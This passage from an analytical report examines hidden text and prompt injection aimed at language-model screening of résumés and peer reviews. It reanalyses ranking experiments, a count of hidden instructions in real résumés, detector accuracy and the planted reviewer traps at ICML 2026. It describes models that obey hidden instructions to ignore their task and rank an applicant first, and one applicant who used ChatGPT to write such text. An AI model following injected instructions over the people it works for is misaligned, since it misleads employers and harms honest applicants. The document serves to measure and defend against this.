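| DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | 1.964 | 6.496 | 4.230 | 4.086 |
| GPT-4o-mini, descriptive sentence | 0.112 | −0.044 | 0.034 | 0.638 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction | 1.028 | 2.636 | 1.832 | 2.364 |

These ceilings assume that the model sorted the two groups correctly without any added text. The study's appendix charts the baseline ranks for the equal pools but not for the mixed ones, though DeepSeek's can be inferred from its gains. Candidates in the weaker group gained 6.496 places on average, and none could finish higher than first, so their average starting rank was at least 7.496. Five candidates out of ten can't average worse than 8th, so the weaker group started between 7.5 and 8 and the stronger group between 3 and 3.5. DeepSeek therefore ranked the candidates almost perfectly by experience before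 any of them added the instruction. GPT-4o-mini's gains are too small to support the same inference, so its ceilings are less certain.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality make the added text less effective on average. This holds for three of the four rows. The average of both groups can be compared directly with the equal pool because the ceiling over all ten candidates is 4.5 places in both. GPT-4o-mini responded less to both texts in the mixed pool, and DeepSeek's response to the descriptive sentence fell by almost half. DeepSeek's response to the instruction did not weaken, with résumés gaining 94% of the possible places in the mixed pool and 91% in the equal one.

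The two sentences probably have different effects because praise is only weak evidence. It can settle a tie, but the model still has to weigh it against five extra years of experience. The instruction tells the model to disregard that experience, and DeepSeek mostly did.

Relative to how far they could rise, the descriptive sentence on DeepSeek helped the stronger candidates more. They gained 73% of the places available to them, while the weaker candidates gained 43%. The weaker candidates gained about twice as many places in absolute terms, a difference Baxi and colleagues report as statistically significant, but they had more than three times as much room to rise.

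Baxi and colleagues also write that a weaker candidate can "occasionally" outrank a stronger one. For DeepSeek and the instruction, this is a large understatement. The weaker candidate's average place with the instruction was at most 8 − 6.496 = 1.504, about half a place below first. Every round in which the candidate finished sixth or lower would add at least five places to that distance, so such rounds can make up at most

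0.504 / 5 = 10%

of the total. In the other 90% or more, the weaker candidate finished in the top five and therefore above at least one candidate with twice the experience.

The descriptive sentence had a more erratic effect. It raised the weaker candidates by an average of 3.038 places across all rounds, but hardly any single round showed a gain of about three places. The candidates rose in only 41% of rounds, and those rises averaged at least 3.038 / 0.41 = 7.4 places. The praise seems either to have had no effect on DeepSeek's ranking or to have moved the candidate from the bottom half almost to the top.

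### When several applicants add the text

Baxi and colleagues then let between one and ten applicants use the same sentence. For each number, they tested every possible group of applicants, such as all 252 groups of five. In their charts for equal pools, the rank gain on DeepSeek fell steadily as more applicants used the sentence, and the success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten did. The instruction followed the same pattern on GPT-4o-mini, but the descriptive sentence had little effect there, however many applicants used it.

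Some of this decline is unavoidable. Suppose the text always lifts its users above everyone else. If k applicants use it, they share the top k places, with an average rank of (k + 1)/2. Their average gain is then

5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2,

and the applicants without the text lose k/2 places on average.

| Applicants using the text | Largest possible average gain for users | Average loss for the others |
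|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | No others left |

Baxi and colleagues attribute the decline to competition for a fixed number of top places, but add that the text stops distinguishing its users once most applicants have it. Competition alone does not explain the results. If the eight applicants using the text always ranked above the other two, many would still rise, with a success rate of 67% if the model otherwise kept its original order and 55% if it shuffled the eight at random. The near-zero rate suggests that DeepSeek had largely returned to the ranking it gave without any added text.

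The mixed pools, where Baxi and colleagues added the text within only one group at a time, support the same conclusion. If all five weaker candidates used a sentence that always worked, they would take the top five places, and their average rank would improve from 8 to 3. They would still gain five places on average, compared with seven for a single user. Yet the gains from the descriptive sentence fell towards zero in this group too, so the praise must have lost most of its influence. A model may give little weight to a phrase that it has just read in five résumés.

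Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in *C-SEO Bench* when they rewrote product descriptions to appeal to language models without giving any commands. GPT-4o-mini recommended products from a list of ten. The best method moved a single retail product up by only 0.36 places, and the gain shrank towards zero as more sellers adopted it.

### What it costs to abstain

When everyone uses the text, the rank gain is zero, but an applicant who left it out could still fall in the ranking. Rank gain compares each user's rank with their rank when nobody cheats, while an applicant deciding whether to use the text has to take the other applicants' behaviour as given.

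Suppose again that the text always works and that k of the other nine applicants use it. An applicant who abstains shares the places below them and has an average rank of (k + 11)/2. An applicant who joins them has an average rank of (k + 2)/2. The difference is

(k + 11)/2 − (k + 2)/2 = 4.5 places,

whatever the value of k. With nine users, the tenth applicant comes last by abstaining and has an average rank of 5.5 by joining. The text then no longer improves on an honest ranking, but everyone still has a reason to use it.

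If the text loses its influence as it spreads, as the success rates suggest for DeepSeek, abstaining costs less. Baxi and colleagues say that they did not model the effects on applicants without the text. The average effect follows from their figures, though, because a ranking only redistributes places. If k users gain G places on average, the others lose

k × G / (10 − k)

places on average. A single user who gains 4.158 places on DeepSeek costs each of the other nine only 0.46 places. With eight users, a gain of just half a place each would cost the other two applicants two places each. A small gain at high adoption can therefore hide a large loss for the few who abstain. The study's logs contain every ranking, so Baxi and colleagues could report these losses without running another experiment.

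Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) measured this choice directly in web search in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend one of four invented products, and varied how many of the four product pages contained text meant to manipulate the model. A seller whose page lacked such text could get more recommendations by adding it, however many of the other pages already had it. But all the sellers together received fewer recommendations than when none of them cheated, partly because Claude 3 Opus, the model behind Perplexity in this test, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several manipulated pages.

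This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant gains by cheating but all are worse off when everyone does. A forced ranking of applicants is slightly different, because there are always ten places, so applicants as a group can't lose any. The employer can still be worse off if the ranking stops reflecting experience. A system that could reject suspicious résumés would be closer to the search case.

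Applicants may still be tempted to add hidden text even if it works less often. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models the same choice as a repeated game and finds that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive. This is plausible for résumés too, because adding a sentence takes almost no effort and even a small chance of ranking higher is worth having if detection carries no penalty.

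For now, most applicants who hide instructions in their résumés would compete with few others doing the same. At the rate of about 1% that Zhang and colleagues found, the other nine résumés in a pool of ten would all be free of hidden instructions 91% of the time. The results for one applicant using them are therefore more relevant to current hiring than the results for eight or nine.

### How far the results carry

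Baxi and colleagues describe their results as evidence about when rankings are vulnerable, not as a general estimate of effect size. They used one job, one résumé template and pools of ten. The ceiling on places gained is (N − 1)/2 for N equal candidates, so it would rise from 4.5 in a pool of ten to 49.5 in a pool of 100. The share of the ceiling is therefore a better figure to apply to other pool sizes than the number of places, although nobody has tested whether that share stays the same.

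This experiment measures a candidate's quality only by years of experience. The sample résumé that Baxi and colleagues print gives that number on the first line, where it is hard to miss. Real candidates differ in many ways, and the instruction might work less well against candidates with several advantages, or better when those advantages are less obvious. Every candidate met the job's minimum requirement, so the tests do not show whether the instruction could lift an unqualified candidate above nine qualified ones.

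Two models are also too few to show which kinds of model are vulnerable. GPT-4o-mini resisted better than DeepSeek here, but it was the most easily influenced model in the Wharton grading experiment. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on ranking search results, with commands inserted into the documents. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions better. The exceptions were two Flan-T5 models, which were highly resistant. Flan-T5 models read the input with one component and write the answer with another. The study tested search results rather than résumés, but its findings suggest that a larger model may not be a safer choice for an employer.

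The order in which an employer's software lists the candidates also affects their ranking. Puerto and colleagues found that moving a retail product to the top of GPT-4o-mini's input raised it by 2.77 places on average, slightly more than the 2.364 places a résumé gained from the instruction on the same model. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Baxi and colleagues shuffled the résumés in every round, but an employer who always lists applicants in the same order could give some of them an advantage of similar size, even if no résumé contains a hidden instruction.

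The prompt did not warn the model about instructions inside résumés. It told the model to judge only by the job posting and the text of each résumé, which includes anything the applicant has added. Baxi and colleagues tested no defences, so it is unknown whether a warning or a marked boundary around each résumé would reduce the gains applicants got with DeepSeek, or whether DeepSeek would then mistakenly rank honest applicants lower.

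## How often hidden text appears in practice, and whether it changed real decisions

In the scoring and ranking experiments, researchers added the text to the résumés. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported on applicants' own files, finding hidden text in about 1% of 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a company that sells recruiting software. The study did not measure whether any of the text helped an applicant.

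### The search of the hireEZ résumés

The study used two collections of résumés. One has 83,277 résumés from hireEZ's candidate-matching product, covering July 2024 to November 2025. The other goes back to July 2019 and has 113,405 résumés from several employers' applicant tracking systems, which store and sort job applications.

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The rule-based detector uses text size, contrast with the background and the marks left on the rendered page to find text that a person could hardly see. It sends only the suspicious excerpts to GPT-5, which classifies each as an attempt to influence screening or a formatting accident. The page-comparison detector gives GPT-5 the page images and the extracted text, and prompts it to identify text missing from the images.

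Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés from the matching product. The researchers then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Real cases among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

By these checks, 86% of the rule-based detector's flags were correct, compared with 93% for page comparison. The rule-based detector's false alarms included decorative text in the background colour and remnants of watermarks left by conversion software. Page comparison sometimes flagged visible text as hidden. It also took about 25 seconds per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds for the rule-based detector, and cost 134 times as much, so the researchers used the rule-based detector for the full count. That detector flagged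 2,030 résumés, or 1.03%.

Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because a detector can miss hidden text, but false alarms inflate the count. If 86% of the 2,030 flags are correct, the detector found about 1,750 real cases, or 0.9% of the résumés.

The true rate could also be well above 1%, because finding no hidden text in 100 unflagged résumés does not establish that it is rare among the other 61,051. If 3% of those contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still include none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). The hand checks are therefore compatible with any rate from about 1% to 4%. Checking 1,000 unflagged résumés and again finding no hidden text would lower the upper end to less than 2%.

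Detecting hidden text also doesn't identify who added it. Some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text, according to Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*. Max Leaming, who heads data science at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, suggests in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) that recruiters or services that send out résumés might add it.

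The data come from a company with a commercial interest in the subject. One of the study's authors works at hireEZ, which uses both detectors in its products. The researchers published their code but withheld the résumés for privacy and contractual reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the count. A vendor might want to exaggerate the problem, but the study's 1% figure is low compared with others in circulation.

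The study has no evidence about effects on hiring. The résumés came without any record of what employers decided, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test the hidden text on working screening systems.

### How many résumés contain an instruction

A language model sorted the hidden text in the flagged résumés. It found explicit instructions in 9.5% of the 993 flagged résumés from the matching product and 4.3% of the 1,037 from the tracking systems. The share of all résumés with an instruction is therefore

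(0.095 × 993 + 0.043 × 1,037) / 196,682 = 139 / 196,682 = 0.07%,

or about 0.7 per 1,000. The rate was higher in the more recent collection, at 1.1 per 1,000 for the matching product and 0.4 for the tracking systems. The study reports no hand check of this sorting, so these rates are approximate.

Zhang and colleagues see the higher share in the newer collection as a sign that instructions may be getting more common. This is possible, but the collections come from different sources, and the older one includes more than three years of résumés from before ChatGPT's release. Counting the instructions by year within the tracking-system collection would be a better test, though the result would be rough with only about 45 cases.

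About 60% of the instructions combined several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its task and then praising the applicant. Another 28% were plain requests. None contained the unnatural strings of characters that researchers produce with automated searches.

The rest of the hidden text was keywords, most often lists of skills. Applicants also hid work experience, credentials and passages copied from job postings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keywords are more reliable than commands because screening software often sorts a résumé into fields before assessing it. That process may drop a command but place a skill in the skills field. They did not test this explanation.

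Defences that only look for commands would therefore miss most of what applicants hide. Zhang and colleagues tested three general prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. PromptGuard found five of the 100 and PromptArmor found seven. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged nearly all the clean résumés.

### The trend since 2019

The half-yearly figures rose and then fell, although the study's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. In the tracking-system collection, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The share in the matching product also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

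Zhang and colleagues estimate that the number of résumés with hidden text at the matching product still grew, because the total grew faster than the share with hidden text fell. The increase matters for a company that has to process these résumés, but it does not mean that a typical applicant became more likely to hide text.

The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but the data can't confirm either explanation. The rates before 2023 mostly reflect the older trick of hiding keywords.

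### Where the higher figures come from

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03% | Zhang and colleagues | hireEZ résumés with hidden text that looked intentional |
| 0.07% | Calculated from the same study | hireEZ résumés with a hidden instruction |
| 1% | Greenhouse's estimate from its own platform | Résumés with a trick of this kind, first half of 2025 |
| About 10% | ManpowerGroup, in interviews | Résumés with hidden text among those it scans with AI |
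| 41% | Greenhouse's survey | US job seekers who say they have used hidden text |

The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that, according to Leaming, ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. He told Dodds that the 10% applied only to résumés scanned by a new system called Sophie, and that the overall share was probably a "single digit percentage".

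Neither article explains what the system counts as hidden text. If it counts formatting accidents, that could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The hireEZ detector's rules flagged suspicious text in roughly 2% of résumés, and GPT-5 judged about half of these cases harmless, so counting every case would only about double the hireEZ rate. The rest of the gap could come from differences between the applicants or between the detectors.

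In a survey of 1,200 US job seekers by Greenhouse, another company that sells hiring software, 41% said they had used hidden text (Fortune, 2025). Of those who had not, 52% said they were considering it. Greenhouse is also the source of one of the estimates that only 1% of résumés contain hidden text.

Part of the difference is that the survey counted people, and someone who had tried the trick once could answer yes. But this would explain the whole gap only if they hardly ever used it. Suppose all job seekers send the same number of applications and Greenhouse detects every trick. For 41% of people to produce 1% of the résumés, they would have to hide text in only

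1% / 41% = 2.4%

of their applications. Even if the true share of résumés were 4%, the figure would be about 10%. Applicants often reuse a résumé, so such sparing use seems unlikely. Some respondents may have understood the question more broadly, for example as including visible keywords copied from a job posting, or the survey may have attracted people who were especially interested in such tricks. Asking respondents for a recent résumé and checking it for hidden text would help explain the gap.

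Greenhouse also found that 65% of US hiring managers had caught applicants using AI deceptively. This figure includes applicants who read from AI-generated scripts or appeared as deepfakes, so it can't be used to estimate how common hidden text is.

### Applicants who won interviews

The Star describes a recent graduate who applied for about 60 psychology jobs with her normal résumé and got one interview. She then asked ChatGPT to help her write hidden instructions, applied for about 30 jobs with the new résumé, and got six interviews. One of the employers hired her.

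If the two résumés had been equally effective, there would be only about a 0.5% chance that at least six of the seven interviews came from the last 30 applications. But journalists are more likely to hear from people for whom the trick seemed to work. If 1,000 people had the same number of applications and interviews, and the hidden text did nothing, about five would still see a result this strong.

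Other things may also have changed between her two rounds of applications, such as the jobs she chose, the time of year or the rest of her résumé. There was no comparison with the same résumé without the hidden text, sent to similar employers at the same time. It is also unknown whether the employers who invited her used a language model.

Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, received five interview invitations within days of uploading a résumé with hidden instructions to the job board Indeed. There is no figure for how many invitations his earlier résumé brought, so his story provides even less evidence that the hidden text had an effect. At least one recruiter rejected him after finding the text.

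Finding hidden text has clearly affected some hiring decisions. Natalie Park, a recruiter for the software company Commercetools, told the New York Times that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidates who use it. Another recruiter called Tom Oliver, an applicant for an engineering job, about a hidden command in his résumé. Oliver did not get the job, but the article does not say that the command was the reason.

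The experts Dodds interviewed mostly doubt that hidden instructions work. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, argues that modern systems look for evidence of specific skills and that a person usually reads the résumé afterwards, often with all the text made visible. Leaming calls the odds of getting past a modern system "incredibly slim". However, he works for a firm that wants to deter the practice, and we can't tell from a system's detections how many instructions it missed. ManpowerGroup has found some instructions only after they got through.

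A field experiment could provide better evidence than these opinions. Researchers would send realistic applications to real job openings, using at least four versions of the same résumé: one unaltered, one with a harmless hidden sentence, one with a hidden instruction and one with hidden keywords. They would choose the version for each opening at random and send only one, because two applications to the same employer would compete with each other.

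Such an experiment would also need many applications. If 5% of ordinary résumés led to an interview, researchers would need about 430 applications per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an increase to 7.5% would take almost 1,500 per version. Some employers would read every résumé themselves, which would make any effect look smaller, so the researchers would need to find out which employers used a model.

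Such an experiment would waste recruiters' time on invented applicants. An employer could instead run old résumés through its own screening system with and without hidden text. This would measure the effect on the system's recommendation but not on the recruiter's decision.

### Markers planted in papers

ICML based its 2026 trap for reviewers on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. In that study, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested three markers that a model would add to its review if it followed a hidden instruction: a made-up citation, a particular opening phrase and a rare technical term. They chose each marker at random so that a reviewer would be unlikely to write it by chance. For example, the citation combined one of 9,999 surnames with one of 11 years, giving 109,989 possibilities.

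The table shows how often the marker appeared when the researchers put the instruction in white text at the end of papers submitted to ICLR 2024. They used 100 papers with each model, except for GPT-4o's web service, where they used 30.

| Model | Made-up citation | Opening phrase | Technical term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web | 100% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-4o, API | 98% | 80% | 82% |
| o1-mini | 100% | 89% | 45% |
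| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 83% | 85% |

The citation column measures only how often a fake citation appeared in the review, and it averages 98.6%. But Lin quotes this number as the success rate of hidden instructions, in a passage about attacks that control reviews and inflate scores. Lin also writes that over 94% of the markers survived "human paraphrasing attempts", but Rao and colleagues used another language model to paraphrase.

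The number covers only white text, although Rao and colleagues describe it in their introduction as an average across models and hiding techniques. The average for the citation was 94.8% with small text in French and 69.4% with an altered font. Averaged over all three techniques, it would be 87.6%.

A model can add a citation that hidden text asks for and still do everything the reviewer asked, including giving its honest rating. A hidden request for a higher score conflicts with the reviewer's request for that rating. A high success rate for a marker such as an added citation therefore shows that the hidden text reached the model and that the model followed one harmless instruction, but not that its score would change. However, GPT-4o followed Collu and colleagues' rating instructions more reliably than their request to mention a theorem.

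Rao and colleagues tested scores separately, in an appendix that Lin does not cite for this purpose. They hid a request for a rating of 9 or 10 in 50 randomly chosen papers and 50 rejected ones. The average rose from 7.0 to 8.24 for the random papers and from 6.96 to 8.6 for the rejected ones. If the model had complied every time, both averages would have been at least 9. If it gave at least a 9 whenever it complied and its other ratings stayed the same on average, it complied in at most

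(8.24 − 7.0) / (9 − 7.0) = 62%

of reviews of the random papers, and 80% for the rejected ones. The appendix doesn't name the model, so these rates can't be matched to a row in the table.

Hidden markers can also miss reviews written by a language model. When Rao and colleagues moved the instruction for the opening phrase from the end of the paper to page 7, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 80% to 21%. Having another model rewrite the review removed the opening phrase every time. Asking GPT-4o whether the paper contained hidden text revealed the citation instruction in only 19% of cases, and in some of those the model still added the marker when asked for a review.

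In *ChatGPT*, Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) also propose that editors plant hidden text to catch reviewers. They call the trap a reliable signal but report no test of it. Their experiment instead used 20 ICLR papers with instructions meant to win praise. Three chat models mostly rated the altered papers between 6 and 8, but the published results don't include ratings of the unaltered papers, so the effect of the instructions is unknown.

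Their detector for hidden text correctly classified ten clean files and ten altered ones. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of clean files would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten.

### What happened at ICML 2026

The clearest case of hidden text changing decisions on a large scale is ICML 2026, where the organisers planted the text themselves. They rejected 497 papers because of how the authors' designated reviewers behaved, regardless of the papers' quality.

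ICML had two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned language models, and Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organisers acted only against reviewers under Policy A, all of whom had chosen it or said they would accept either. ICML's *LLM Policy* had warned that reviewers who violated the rules could have their own submissions rejected.

The organisers' figures are consistent after one correction. Agarwal and colleagues first linked the 497 rejected papers to all 506 reviewers caught, then corrected the number of reviewers to 398, explaining that the other 108 were not designated reviewers for active submissions. The Transmitter gives matching totals, but its source is Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and co-wrote the study by Rao and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm them.

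Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They did not publish the calculation, but its plausibility can be checked. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 = 14.4 billion

possible pairs. By the method of Rao and colleagues, the probability of any false flag is at most the number of such pairs that occur in all the honest reviews, divided by 14.4 billion. A probability of 0.0001 therefore allows about 1.4 million pairs. The 795 flagged reviews were about 1% of the total, so there were roughly 80,000 reviews, and each could contain 18 pairs on average. A review with six dictionary phrases has 15 pairs, so the stated probability is plausible.

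The calculation covers only reviews that contained both phrases by coincidence. The manual check was meant to catch any that contained them because the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and quoted it in a complaint.

The 795 reviews are a minimum count of the rule-breaking, because the trap was easy to avoid and publicly known for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues think it may have caught only the most careless cases, where reviewers copied a model's output unchanged. Of the 506 reviewers, 51 had used a model in more than half of their reviews, and the organisers removed those 51 from the reviewer pool.

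None of this measures whether authors' hidden instructions changed any decisions at ICML. The conference also assigned some reviewers at random to one of its two policies, and comparing the outcomes could show whether allowing language models changes reviewers' scores. But to measure the effect of hidden instructions, the organisers would have to vary the instructions, for instance by having models review copies of the papers with and without them after the decisions were final.

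NeurIPS 2026 may have used a weaker version of the trap. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey told The Transmitter that she found the same hidden prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' copy of her own paper. The examples in the article are ordinary phrases that a person might well write in a review. If every paper used the same few phrases, reviewers would lose the protection against false accusations that random selection provides. The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the trap less effective.

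Planted markers also make it harder to count how many authors hide instructions, because a scan of the copies that NeurIPS sent to reviewers would find hidden text that the authors never wrote. One reviewer, Sören Auer, blamed a paper's authors for such text and withdrew his objection only after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it online.
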